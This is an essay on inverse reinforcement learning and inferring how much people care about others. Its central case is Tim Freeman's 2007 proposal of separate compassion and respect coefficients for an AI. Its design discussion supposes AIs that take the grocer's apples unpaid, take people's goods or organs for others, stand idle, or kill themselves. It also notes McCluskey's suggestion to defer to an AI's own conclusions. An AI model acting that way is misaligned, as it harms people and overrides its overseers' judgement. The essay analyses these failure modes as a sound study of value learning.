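# Inferring how much an agent respects and cares about others: consideration for others in inverse reinforcement learning

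## What it means to infer that an agent cares about others

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. Engineers use it to learn driving behaviour and route preferences from people, who can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. The standard model has one decision maker with one set of rewards. But people also act for the sake of others, or hold back to avoid harming them. The observer (the system that does the inferring) then has to judge how much of a person's behaviour comes from consideration, which here means any way in which others count in her choices.

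Suppose a woman and a man reach a door at the same moment, and she steps aside. She may care whether he is delayed, or she may step aside out of habit, without noticing who is there. She may also be afraid of him, or hope that he will do her a favour later.

Suppose an AI assistant sees this and later acts on her behalf. If it mistakes habit for care, it may give her parking space to a colleague who needs it more, which will annoy her. If it mistakes fear for care, it may put her in the man's way again, when she would much rather avoid him. If it mistakes the hope of a favour for care, it will expect her to be just as generous to people who can never repay her. Conversely, if it mistakes real care for self-interest, it will push past strangers on her behalf whenever there is nothing to gain by waiting.

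### From choices to rewards

Ng and Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A state s describes the agent's situation, and an action a is something the agent can do in it. The reward r(s,a) is a number that scores action a in state s. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. IRL tries to infer the reward from a policy or a sample of behaviour.

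Economists had long worked on nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that the two fields arrived at the same formula for choice. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters.

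The shared formula is the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule. If U(a) is the total value of an action to the agent, including what it leads to later, then

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The parameter β sets the choice noise. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes its best option almost every time. Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields explain the noise differently. In the economists' model the agent always does what is best for her, given things that the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag or a late train. Some IRL methods treat the same variation as error. So when the woman for once goes through the door first, she had a reason on the economists' account, and on the other account she slipped.

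Under the rule, the probability of choosing either of two options depends only on β and the difference in their values. Suppose an observer assumes β = 1 and thinks a man is equally likely to value tea one unit above coffee or coffee one unit above tea. The man then has a 73% chance of choosing tea if he prefers it and a 27% chance if he prefers coffee. If he chooses tea, the observer's belief that he prefers it rises from 50% to 73% by Bayes' rule, and a second choice of tea would raise it to 88%. The observer learns more from each choice if he assumes the man chooses more carefully. With β = 3, the first choice alone would raise the belief to 95%.

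### A weight on someone else's reward

The simplest way to write consideration into this model is to add the other person's reward, multiplied by a number:

combined utility = own reward + w × the other's reward.

An agent's own reward is what she gets from the outcome, leaving aside any concern for others. The number w is her welfare weight.

With invented figures for the door example, going first is worth 3 to the woman and 0 to the man, and stepping aside is worth 2 to each of them. If she gives his gain a weight of 1, going first totals 3 and stepping aside totals 4, so she favours stepping aside. With a weight of 0, the totals are 3 and 2, so she favours going first. With a weight of −1, his gain counts against stepping aside and the totals are 3 and 0, so she favours going first more strongly. At β = 1, the chances that she steps aside are 73%, 27% and 5% respectively.

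An indifferent person and a malicious one would both go first here, so seeing her go first once does little to show which she is. It would help more to see whether she pulls the door shut on him after going through, if doing so takes her half a unit of effort and leaves him 2 units worse off. An indifferent person would not bother. A person with a weight of −1 would pull it shut, because she values that outcome at 4.5 and leaving the door alone at 3.

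The weight also depends on how the observer measures the other person's reward. If the observer doubles all the man's reward values, the same behaviour yields half the weight. And a single w gives equal weight to harms and benefits of the same size, so it poorly describes someone who takes great care not to hurt others but seldom goes out of her way to help them. Describing her would take separate weights for harm and benefit.

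The weight that an AI should itself place on others is separate from the weight it should attribute to someone it watches. An assistant that works for a kind person and a spiteful one should attribute a weight of about 1 to the kind person and below 0 to the spiteful one, however much concern for others its designers gave it. A benevolent assistant may still judge people badly, since it may wrongly assume that everyone resembles it. Many proposals, however, tie the AI's own weight to the one it infers. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the usual form of value learning, in which the AI infers a person's values and then tries to maximise them. If such an AI mistakenly inferred a weight of −1, it would act on that weight.

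### Many rewards fit one behaviour

IRL has trouble identifying a unique reward function even when no second person is involved, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not determine her reward function. In a world with ten states and three actions in each, the policy supplies only twenty independent numbers, because the three probabilities in a state must add up to one, while the reward function has thirty. In one well-known family of alternatives, we choose any function h of the state and add to the reward at every step the discounted expected value of h at the next state, minus h at the current state. Along any path these terms cancel except at the ends, so her best policy stays the same. *A Lecture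 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour alone fixes the reward only up to such a function, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also vary wherever the agent never goes. So someone who has never had the chance to profit from hurting another person has given no direct evidence of whether she would take it.

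These differences matter when circumstances change. A woman who takes the lift to get to her office behaves like a woman who takes it because she enjoys lifts, but the two may behave differently if the lift stops short of the office floor. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

Consideration adds a further ambiguity, because an agent's own reward and its concern for the other combine into a single reward function. Even an IRL method that recovered this function exactly would return only the total. To split the total into its two parts, the observer must know something about each from another source. Suppose the observer assumes that going first is worth 3 to the woman and, seeing her step aside 73% of the time, infers that she gives the other person's reward a weight of 1. If she was in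 no hurry, and going first was worth only 2 to her, the correct weight is one half. The model fits her behaviour perfectly in both cases.

Habit can stand in for concern altogether. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options with limited attention, and writes the logarithm of the odds of a choice as

η + β × (the gap in reward),

where η is a default tendency that has nothing to do with the reward and β reflects how closely the person attends. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three quantities. For any rewards and any levels of attention that an observer cares to propose, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

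Someone who steps aside for a man in the hope of a favour is acting for their own reward. De Font-Reaulx gives the parallel case of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A simple IRL system may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding to her in itself, when she values it only because it makes flu less likely. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. If stepping aside raises the chance of a favour from 10% to 50%, and the favour is worth 5 units, the courtesy gains 2 units of value even if the person has no concern for the man.

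With the invented figures for the door and β = 1, all four explanations can produce the same frequency. Each entry is the chance that she steps aside.

| Explanation | Ordinary door | He gains nothing by going first | He can neither repay nor punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care: a welfare weight of 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Habit: a default of 2 in favour of stepping aside | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Fear: going first brings expected trouble worth −2 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
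| Hope: stepping aside brings an expected favour worth 2 | 73% | 73% | 27% |

We could not tell these explanations apart by watching her at the ordinary door, however often we watched. A mixture, such as half the care and half the habit, would also fit her behavior. Observing her in situations that remove one motive would help. If she is courteous because she cares, her courtesy fades when it does the man no good. Courtesy that comes from fear or hope fades when he has no power over her. Seeing her with a man who could repay her but not punish her would separate fear from hope. Real situations seldom remove only one motive, since a man who gains nothing from a courtesy is also less likely to return it.

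*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes this remedy precise for ordinary rewards. It shows that if an agent's choices follow a softmax-type rule, its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, can determine the reward up to a constant. Cases where several agents act at once need a separate theorem. The single-agent result assumes that the reward stays the same in both environments, which may not hold for concern between people, since the woman may care about a colleague and not about a stranger.

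### Errors and learning

So far the woman has known what her actions do. But people are often wrong about this, and an observer can mistake their error for a preference. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. The act alone fits both explanations, but an observer who already knew that Ben hates anchovies would have reason to favour the second.

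More data does not necessarily solve this problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and misperceives some of the results in a fixed way. The paper proves that this user's sequence of actions has exactly the same distribution as that of a user who perceives results accurately in a world with different success rates. Suppose the woman's courtesy helps one person in five, and she mistakenly sees relief in half of the faces that show none. She will behave like someone who sees accurately and whose courtesy helps three people in five. An observer that has only her actions, and does not independently know how often she helps, can only guess which of the two she is.

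Intervention helps the observer identify some kinds of bias. Suppose the user discounts bad news about options she already believes in. The observer can test for this by forcing a run of failures, because a biased user will persist after a clear-sighted one would have given up. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run is enough under their assumptions, though the same test can fail when the user has a fixed misperception. These are theorems about an idealised learner, and forcing failures on real people would have drawbacks.

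Choice noise causes a similar confusion. In Xing's analysis, even an observer that knows the default tendency can infer only the product of β and the reward gap. A woman who steps aside 73% of the time may have β = 1 and a welfare weight of 1. She may just as well choose more carefully (β = 2) and have a weight of 0.75, or choose less carefully (β = 0.5) and have a weight of 1.5. Observers often deal with this by fixing β in advance at one value for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that one fixed value is inadequate for real human feedback, because biases and context systematically distort choices.

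Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, in nearly 32,000 trials. The choices gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other. The response times gave a little more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Participants also differed sixfold in how strongly the same difference affected their choices, which is evidence against using a single β for everyone. The experiment doesn't show whether response times are as informative when people weigh their own interests against someone else's, since judging angles involves no such conflict.

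The observed agent may also still be learning what is good for it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer that sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. They first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn the best action by copying the learner's latest choice, but it has no general guarantee of learning more, because a learner that always takes the same action may value only that action or value all the actions equally. Similarly, if the woman steps aside every time and never errs, we can infer from the figures for the door that her weight is at least one half, but we cannot put an upper limit on it.

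Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further with a learner that follows the softmax rule and whose estimates of its own rewards improve over time. Because the learner sometimes takes the worse action, the observer can use how often it takes each one to work out the difference in reward. When β = 1, a split of 73 to 27 implies a difference of one unit. If the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The method requires a known β and a fixed total for the rewards, and its guarantee weakens when some actions are very rare.

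Their learner is discovering its own rewards. With someone still learning what other people want, the observer also has to work out how much that person has learned. A new employee who lets the door swing back on the people behind him may not have noticed how heavy it is. An observer that averaged over his first month would estimate a low welfare weight, but only his behaviour after he had seen the door hit someone would show whether that estimate was right.

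## Freeman's 2007 proposal: one weight for helping, another for harming

In 2007 Tim Freeman proposed an AI with two welfare weights, one for benefits and one for harms. He set out the idea in the paper *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence* and defended it on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. This account is based on two of his posts to that list, from November and December 2007.

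Freeman wanted to decide how much an AI should care about people. The same rule can also describe how much a person cares about others, and an observer can try to infer that person's weights for helping and harming from what they do. Both uses require deciding what counts as a harm and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

### Working out what people want

Freeman's AI first looks for explanations of what it has seen people do. Each explanation must cover everyone at once, including guesses about what people believe and what they are trying to achieve. The AI gives each explanation a starting probability using the speed prior, which favours explanations that a short, fast computer program could produce. It then estimates how much utility each person would get from each outcome, using the explanations that fit the evidence and giving the most weight to the simple ones.

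Wei Dai, another member of the list, doubted that this would work when a person talks to the AI. Suppose a man asks it for an apple. What he wants to achieve by asking depends on what he expects the AI to do, but what the AI will do depends on what it thinks he expects, so the reasoning is circular. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, replied that his algorithm makes only one pass. Each explanation of the man's beliefs takes his state of mind as input and produces, among other things, what the AI thinks he expects it to do. If he has reasoned further than that, his reasoning is part of the explanation of his beliefs, and the preference for simplicity keeps it short. Dai also asked how the AI would know whether to buy the apple or pick it. Freeman said this would depend on how the man and other people had behaved before.

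*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) later treated a similar task as Bayesian inverse planning, in which the observer updates its beliefs about a person's utility function as it watches her choose. The paper focuses on people who have false beliefs or plan badly, whose errors an observer may mistake for preferences.

A preference for simple explanations does not remove this difficulty. Suppose a woman holds a door for a man. She may wish him well and act sensibly on that wish, or she may wish him ill and always pick the action that serves her wishes worst. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and in a computer program the second would need only two extra minus signs. We reject the second because we assume that people pursue their aims with some competence, and her behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption.

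### The two coefficients

Once the AI has its estimates, it compares each person's utility after an action with a baseline. Let gᵢ be the amount by which the action leaves person i above the baseline, and hᵢ the amount by which it leaves her below. At least one of the two is always zero. The rule in Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, then comes to

AI's utility = Σ (cᵢ·gᵢ − rᵢ·hᵢ),

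where the sum runs over everyone the action affects. The number cᵢ is the AI's compassion coefficient for that person, which sets how much it values helping her. The number rᵢ is its respect coefficient, which sets how much it wants to avoid hurting her. Each person has her own pair, so an AI could care more about some people than about others.

If we plot the AI's utility against one person's utility, the line has slope c above the baseline and slope r below it. The line has a kink at the baseline unless c and r are equal, in which case it is straight and the two coefficients act as a single welfare weight.

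Suppose the AI can take something worth 3 units to Ann and give it to Bob, for whom it is worth 4. If the respect and compassion coefficients are both 1, the transfer scores 4 − 3 = +1, and the AI makes it. If the respect coefficient is 10 and the compassion coefficient is still 1, the transfer scores 4 − 30 = −26, and the AI doesn't make it. Bob would have to gain more than 30 units for the AI to take 3 from Ann.

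Respect in this sense can be outweighed by enough benefit to others. If taking Ann's kidney would harm her by 100 units, the AI would still take it once 1,001 other people each stood to gain one unit, whereas an absolute prohibition would rule out the operation however many people stood to gain.

### Would one weight be enough?

Joshua Fox, also on the list, did not see why Freeman needed two concepts. He argued that compassion and respect both require the AI to take account of another agent's utility, and that the AI can already give different agents different weights. Freeman answered by going through the possible settings.

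Freeman ruled out negative coefficients because an AI that valued hurting people would not be friendly. He also rejected a respect coefficient lower than the compassion coefficient, saying only that the consequences were hard to understand and did not seem useful. For example, with compassion at 1 and respect at one half, moving 4 units from Ann to Bob scores 4 − 2 = +2, and moving them back scores another +2. An AI that judged each action separately would move the same goods back and forth forever.

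Fox had equal coefficients in mind. Freeman thought that they would lead to "Robin Hood" behaviour, in which the AI takes something from one person whenever someone else needs it slightly more. It might take money or internal organs. People who are better off than their neighbours and enjoy it would want to get rid of such an AI if they understood it. To avoid that conflict, Freeman looked for a ratio of respect to compassion high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off if someone built the AI and it worked as designed.

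But an AI with a very high ratio of respect to compassion would tend to do nothing, because most actions slightly harm somebody. Freeman pointed out that even his own breathing used up oxygen that others could have had. An AI that had to breathe and had respect but no compassion would probably kill itself to prevent this small harm.

Freeman proposed setting the ratio of the harming weight to the helping weight as high as possible while still giving the AI a motive to prevent most violent crime. Stopping a mugging helps the victim but deprives the mugger of something he wanted, so the AI has to count a harm as well as a benefit. Suppose the victim would lose 50 units and the mugger would gain 4. At a ratio of 10 to 1, intervening scores 50 − 40 = +10. At 15 to 1, it scores 50 − 60 = −10, so the AI doesn't intervene. Freeman guessed that the limit was about 10 to 1. He suggested improving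 on this guess by showing the AI videos of violent crimes and having it compare the victims' estimated losses with the perpetrators' estimated gains.

This reply explains why Freeman wanted two coefficients, but not why Fox's different weights for different people could not replace them. Suppose the AI refuses to take 3 from Ann to give Bob 4, and also refuses to take 3 from Bob to give Ann 4. If it has one weight for each person, the first refusal requires 4·w(Bob) < 3·w(Ann) and the second requires 4·w(Ann) < 3·w(Bob). Adding the two inequalities shows that the weights sum to less than zero, so at least one is negative, which means the AI wishes that person harm. An AI with a compassion coefficient of 1 and a respect coefficient of 10 refuses both transfers while wishing both people well.

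Fox still has a point about the concepts. The same mathematics could describe an AI with one attitude, concern for people's welfare, which grows stronger when they fall below the baseline. Freeman's argument depends on the change of slope, whatever we call each side.

### Reading the coefficients from behaviour

Now suppose that the agent with the coefficients is a person, and an observer wants to find out what they are. Her combined utility is

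own reward + c × (the other's gain) − r × (the other's loss).

Suppose she turns down 4 units for herself because getting them would take 1 unit from a colleague. She also declines to give up 1 unit of her own to give him 4. If she had a single welfare weight w, the first choice would require 4 − w < 0, so w > 4, and the second would require 4w − 1 < 0, so w < 0.25. No single w satisfies both conditions, but two coefficients can, with r above 4 and c below 0.25.

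An observer that assumes a single weight may not notice a problem, because choice noise can explain the inconsistent choices. Suppose it has seen both refusals equally often and assumes a softmax rule with β = 1. The weight that makes the refusals most likely is then about −0.03. The observer would conclude that she doesn't care about her colleague at all, and would expect her to take the 4 units at his expense 98% of the time, although she has refused every time. The estimate is so low because the second choice affects four units of the colleague's welfare and the first affects only one. Any weight large enough to explain the first refusal would make the second almost impossible.

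The observer can narrow down each of the two coefficients separately by varying the offers. In the table, the woman always takes her best option.

| Offer | Her choice | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| She gains 4, the colleague loses 1 | Refuses | r is above 4 |
| She gains 6, the colleague loses 1 | Accepts | r is below 6 |
| She pays 1, the colleague gains 4 | Refuses | c is below 0.25 |
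| She pays 1, the colleague gains 8 | Accepts | c is above 0.125 |
| She gains nothing, one stranger loses 3, another gains 4 | Refuses | r is more than 1.33 times c, if she has the same pair for both strangers |

Offers that would help the colleague are evidence only about c, and offers that would hurt him are evidence only about r. So an observer who has watched a woman volunteer at a food bank for years may know her compassion coefficient well and have no idea whether she would cheat a customer. The last row, unlike the others, gives only a comparison between the coefficients. The choices of a bystander with nothing to gain or lose can show that she minds harm more than she values help, but not how much of her own reward she would give up to help someone or to avoid harming them.

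The first four rows imply that r is between 16 and 48 times c, but this assumes that the observer measures the colleague's gains and losses correctly. Suppose the observer counts them in pounds, and losing £10 hurts the colleague five times as much as gaining £10 pleases him. Someone who gave his utility a single, constant weight would then seem to have a respect coefficient five times her compassion coefficient. The observer could check how much more his losses matter to him by watching him make choices that affect only himself, such as whether to accept small bets at good odds. A single coefficient would explain the woman's refusals only if his losses mattered to him more than sixteen times as much as equal gains.

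Researchers have since fitted models with several social parameters to people's judgements of each other. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants watch someone choose between two ways of allocating payoffs between himself and another person, and then predict his next choice. They model the participants as updating beliefs about continuous parameters such as self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. Envy and guilt usually concern who is ahead, so the kink in such models normally lies where the two people have equal amounts. Freeman's kink lies where the other person becomes worse off than the baseline. An observer therefore has to choose both where to put the kink and how many coefficients to use.

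### Harm compared with what?

An aunt sends her nephew £50 every month, then stops. Whether she has harmed him or merely stopped helping depends on the baseline. She has harmed him if we compare his position with last month's, but not if we compare it with what he had a right to. A third baseline is what would have happened if she had done nothing. By that baseline, stopping is a harm if she paid by standing order, because the money would have kept coming, but only a withheld benefit if she wrote a cheque each month. It would be strange if our estimate of her respect for her nephew depended on her method of payment.

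Freeman's breathing example shows the same difficulty. If the baseline is a world in which the AI carries on as usual, its breathing harms nobody. Killing itself would leave everyone else slightly better off, but an AI with no compassion would not value that. Freeman's conclusion that it would kill itself follows only if the baseline is a world in which the AI uses no oxygen. His argument about crime also depends on the baseline. Stopping the mugger harms him if the baseline is a successful robbery. If the baseline is what he is entitled to, stopping him does not harm him, and violent crime no longer limits how high the respect coefficient can go.

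The choice of baseline matters just as much to an observer. Suppose a woman gives a colleague a lift home, which leaves her 1 unit worse off and him 4 units better off than if he had walked. If the baseline is that he walks, she has given up 1 unit to give him 4, so her compassion coefficient is at least 0.25. If she had promised him the lift, and the baseline is that he gets it, she has passed up a gain of 1 unit that would have left him 4 units worse off, so her respect coefficient is at least 0.25. The predictions differ because under the first baseline she will probably offer similar lifts to people she has promised nothing, while under the second she may never have offered a lift she didn't already owe.

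More data can help the observer find her baseline in one situation at a time. If the observer could see what she would give up for each additional unit of the colleague's welfare, it might find that she gives up a lot to keep him from falling below a certain level and very little to raise him above it. That level would be her baseline for him that day. But the observer still needs a rule for finding the baseline in a new situation. The baseline may depend on what the colleague has, what he expects or what she has promised. Unless the observer assumes such a rule in advance, it can explain each new choice by moving the baseline, and the two coefficients then predict very little.

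The observer must also decide where one action ends and the next begins. A vaccination causes a child 1 unit of pain today and spares him 5 units of illness later. A nurse with a respect coefficient of 10 and a compassion coefficient of 1 would score the whole episode at +4, because he ends up 4 units better off. If she scored the pain and the protection separately, she would get −10 + 5 = −5 and refuse to give the injection. An observer that assumed the wrong scoring method would badly misjudge her respect for the child from her willingness to inject him.

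Fox had raised the problem of how to divide behaviour into transactions and time periods, and suggested discounting later utility at a constant rate. Freeman agreed that discounting would remove some odd behaviour but thought it would add more. Suppose the AI discounts by 10% a year while the economy grows by 20%, and a unit of utility always costs the same amount of money. Money that could buy 100 units now could buy 120 next year, worth 108 after discounting. The AI would do better by waiting and would face the same choice the next year, so it would put off satisfying anybody for as long as these conditions lasted. Freeman also did not know how to bound the AI's search without a fixed end date. He suspected that a reasonable solution would have the AI infer how people discount time together with what they want.

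### One person's units and another's

Dai's second objection was that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine a single utility function. If we double all of an agent's utilities, or add 100 to each, its best choice stays the same, so many utility functions fit the same behaviour. Dai saw no obvious way to average one person's possible utility functions with another's. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

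Freeman replied that his AI would store each person's utility as a whole number within fixed limits, say from 0 to 1,023. Many of the constants Dai wanted to add or multiply by would push some utility outside those limits, and the AI would discard any explanation in which that happened. Because everyone's utilities would share the same limited range, taking a weighted average would be simple arithmetic.

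The limits exclude less than this suggests. Suppose the AI has found an explanation in which a man's utilities run from 0 to 400. If we double them all, they run from 0 to 800, which still fits, and the man would make the same choices (if he chooses with some noise, we also halve his β). Watching a woman who cares about him would not determine the scale either, because doubling his utilities only halves the weight that the AI infers she gives them.

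However, the choice of scale can reverse a decision. With equal weights, taking 3 from Ann to give Bob 4 scored +1. If we halve Bob's scale, his gain becomes 2 and the transfer scores −1.

To fix the scale completely, Freeman would have to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1,023. Philosophers call this the zero-one rule, except that they set the best outcome at 1. The rule is a convention about how to treat people, and nothing in their behaviour shows that the best outcome matters equally to everybody.

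The philosopher Daniel Hausman attacked this convention in 1995. As the discussion of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, emphasizes, he takes utility to be only an index of where an outcome comes in a person's ranking, not a substance that one person can have more of than another. Hausman argued that, on this view, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, and that the rule is unfair. He concluded that well-being cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences, because an acceptable account of well-being must allow fair comparisons. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only option, and that his demand for fair comparisons, if correct, would also undermine other plausible accounts of well-being.

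If Weintraub is right, Freeman's AI might have other ways to compare people, though it would need more than a limit on the size of its numbers to find them. The zero-one rule could lead the AI to treat someone badly. Suppose a man cares so much about his football team that winning the league takes up 900 of his 1,023 points, while keeping the sight in one eye is worth only 100. A woman values a good holiday at 150. If the AI can either save his eye or pay for her holiday, and gives both people the same compassion coefficient, it will pay for the holiday. A high respect coefficient will not help him if the AI counts both actions as benefits.

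Freeman's second reply was that people make these comparisons all the time. He expected everyone to agree that his desire to stay alive the next day was greater than Dai's desire to eat dinner, which Dai probably had. He argued that if humans can make such a comparison, some algorithm must be able to as well, by the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, the view that a computer can carry out any procedure that anyone can). In any case, an AI would often have to choose between helping one person and helping another.

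This argument is stronger than the one about bounded numbers, but it shows only that a computer could reproduce our comparisons, not that it could derive them from behaviour alone. When we judge that one person wants to live more than another wants to eat dinner, we draw on what we know about being human, including what hunger feels like. An AI that copied our judgement would need that knowledge or a substitute for it. It would also copy our mistakes about people whose lives are unlike ours.

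Freeman's example is also unusually easy. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a middle way between theories that assume exact comparisons and theories that allow none. If no comparison is possible, all outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing are equally good. With approximate comparisons, we can rank some of these outcomes, such as life for one person against dinner for another, and leave closer cases undecided.

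When the respect coefficient is high, the AI can rely on rougher comparisons of people's gains and losses. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it rightly refuses to take 3 from Ann to give Bob 4 unless it overestimates Bob's gain by a factor of more than 7.5. At equal weights, it would take 3 from Ann if it overestimated a gain of 2 for Bob as 4. However, a high coefficient only protects against wrongly interfering with people. In the mugging, where intervening scored +10, the AI would stand by if it overestimated the mugger's gain by a third.

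An observer studying one woman's concern for one colleague is in a better position than Freeman's AI. Doubling the colleague's utilities halves both her coefficients, so their ratio stays the same. The conclusion that she minds harming him between 16 and 48 times as much as she values helping him therefore holds on any scale, although it still depends on the baseline. Her compassion coefficient of between 0.125 and 0.25 does depend on the scale, as does any claim that she cares more about this colleague than about another, since that requires comparing the two colleagues. A later theorem fixes the scale under further assumptions, but the offers in the table cannot.

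### Paying the grocer

In his blog post *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, Peter McCluskey (2007) raised a different objection to the respect coefficient. He thought Freeman's proposal came close to what we would need if computing power were unlimited. But he thought Freeman was adjusting parameters to match present-day intuitions when he should have trusted the AI to work out what served people best. His example was Freeman's concern about whether an AI sent to fetch apples would pay the grocer. If property rights are good for people, McCluskey argued, an AI that had inferred people's utilities could work this out by modelling their effects. If it reached a different conclusion, and our other checks on the AI showed no fault, perhaps we should accept that it had found something better.

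Suppose the apples are worth 4 to the customer and 3 to the grocer. An AI with equal coefficients that considers only these two values will take the apples without paying, for a score of +1. But if other shopkeepers hear of it and start locking up their goods, leaving everyone worse off by 5 units in total, the score falls to −4. An AI that takes this wider harm into account will pay, even if it has no special respect for property.

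McCluskey's argument works only if these effects exist and the AI gets them right. If nobody would notice the missing apples, the score goes back to +1 and the AI takes them. The grocer would probably object, though McCluskey could say that taking them is the correct answer. The argument also needs accurate estimates of utility. McCluskey saw no clear explanation of how the AI would infer these from behaviour, though he had not read Freeman's source code and allowed that it might contain one. If the estimates are poor, a high respect coefficient at least keeps an AI from taking things for a small gain that may not be real.

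The same question arises about a person who always pays the grocer. She may have a high respect coefficient, or she may weigh harms and benefits equally and believe that shops would suffer if people stole from them. In a busy shop, both motives lead to the same behaviour. An observer would learn more by watching her at an unattended stall with an honesty box, if the shopper believed that nobody would ever know whether she had paid and that one missing payment would not change how the stall was run. With equal coefficients, she would take the apples without paying whenever they were worth more to her than the payment was to the grocer. If she paid anyway, that would be evidence of a separate respect for the grocer, though she might also be paying out of habit.

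## Two people who care about each other

Concern is often mutual. Suppose Alice and Beth are sisters who care about each other. Alice gets a job she wanted, and Beth is pleased for her. An observer that models Alice has to decide whether Beth's pleasure gives Alice another reason to want the job.

In the simplest model it doesn't. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls the welfare weight a "caring factor" and applies it only to the other person's own well-being, leaving out whatever that person feels about anyone else. Let A and B be the sisters' own rewards, a Alice's welfare weight on Beth, and b Beth's welfare weight on Alice. Their combined utilities are then

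U(Alice) = A + a·B

U(Beth) = B + b·A.

Alternatively, Alice may value everything that Beth values, including Beth's concern for Alice:

U(Alice) = A + a·U(Beth)

U(Beth) = B + b·U(Alice).

Russell avoids this version because it is circular. Alice's utility depends on Beth's, which depends on Alice's. He accepts that it sometimes has a stable solution, and with two people the solution takes two lines of algebra. Putting Beth's equation into Alice's gives U(Alice) = A + a·B + ab·U(Alice), and collecting the terms gives

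U(Alice) = (A + a·B) / (1 − ab).

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the job is worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Beth. In Russell's model, Alice's utility rises by 3 and Beth's by 1.5. In the circular model, Alice's rises by 4, which is 3 from the job plus half of Beth's gain, and Beth's rises by 2, which is half of Alice's gain. A commenter on the forum post *Taking into account another’s preferences* compared the effect to reflections in a pair of mirrors. Alice is pleased, Beth is pleased for her, Alice is pleased that Beth is pleased, and each round adds less than the one before.

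If the weights are high, the reflections fade slowly. At 0.9 each, the job worth 3 raises Alice's utility by nearly 16. If ab is exactly 1, the sum doesn't converge. If both weights are 2, the divisor is −3, and the formula absurdly implies that any gain to either sister makes both worse off. Russell's model works for two people who each put the other first. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when a larger group of people who care about each other's utilities has a single consistent solution. A single solution is guaranteed if each person's weights on everyone else, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1.

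As long as ab is below 1, the divisor is positive and scales the values of all of Alice's options equally. She ranks her options in the same order in both models, so if she always takes her best option, we cannot tell from her choices which model is right.

The divisor does affect behavior when choices are noisy. Suppose Alice and Beth replace the woman and the man at the door, with the same rewards, and that Alice's weight is 1, Beth's is 0.5 and β = 1. In Russell's model, Alice steps aside 73% of the time, as the woman did. In the circular model, the advantage of stepping aside doubles from 1 unit to 2, so she steps aside 88% of the time. An observer that saw the 88% and assumed Russell's model with β = 1 would estimate her weight at 1.5. It could avoid this mistake by first watching Alice choose between things that affect only her, such as tea and coffee. The divisor makes those choices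 more consistent too, so the observer would estimate β at 2 and then find the correct weight of 1.

### A third person

The two models come apart when Alice and Beth are not the only people involved. Suppose Beth gives her friend Carol a weight of 0.5. Alice gives Beth a weight of 0.5 and has no feelings about Carol. In Russell's model Alice ignores Carol. In the circular model Beth's utility is B + 0.5·C, where C is Carol's own reward, and Alice values half of that:

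U(Alice) = A + 0.5·B + 0.25·C.

Alice acts as if she gave Carol a weight of 0.25. If driving Carol to the station leaves Alice 1 unit worse off and Carol 6 units better off, Alice will drive her, because a quarter of 6 is 1.5, which is more than 1.

An observer that saw the lift might conclude that Alice is fond of Carol. It would learn more if Beth and Carol fell out. Alice would keep giving Carol lifts if she cared about her directly, and would stop if she had only been doing it for Beth. The observer could also check whether Alice helps Carol when Beth will never hear about it. In the circular model she does, because Beth wants Carol to do well whether or not she hears about it. If Alice cares only about how Beth feels, she has no reason to help Carol in secret.

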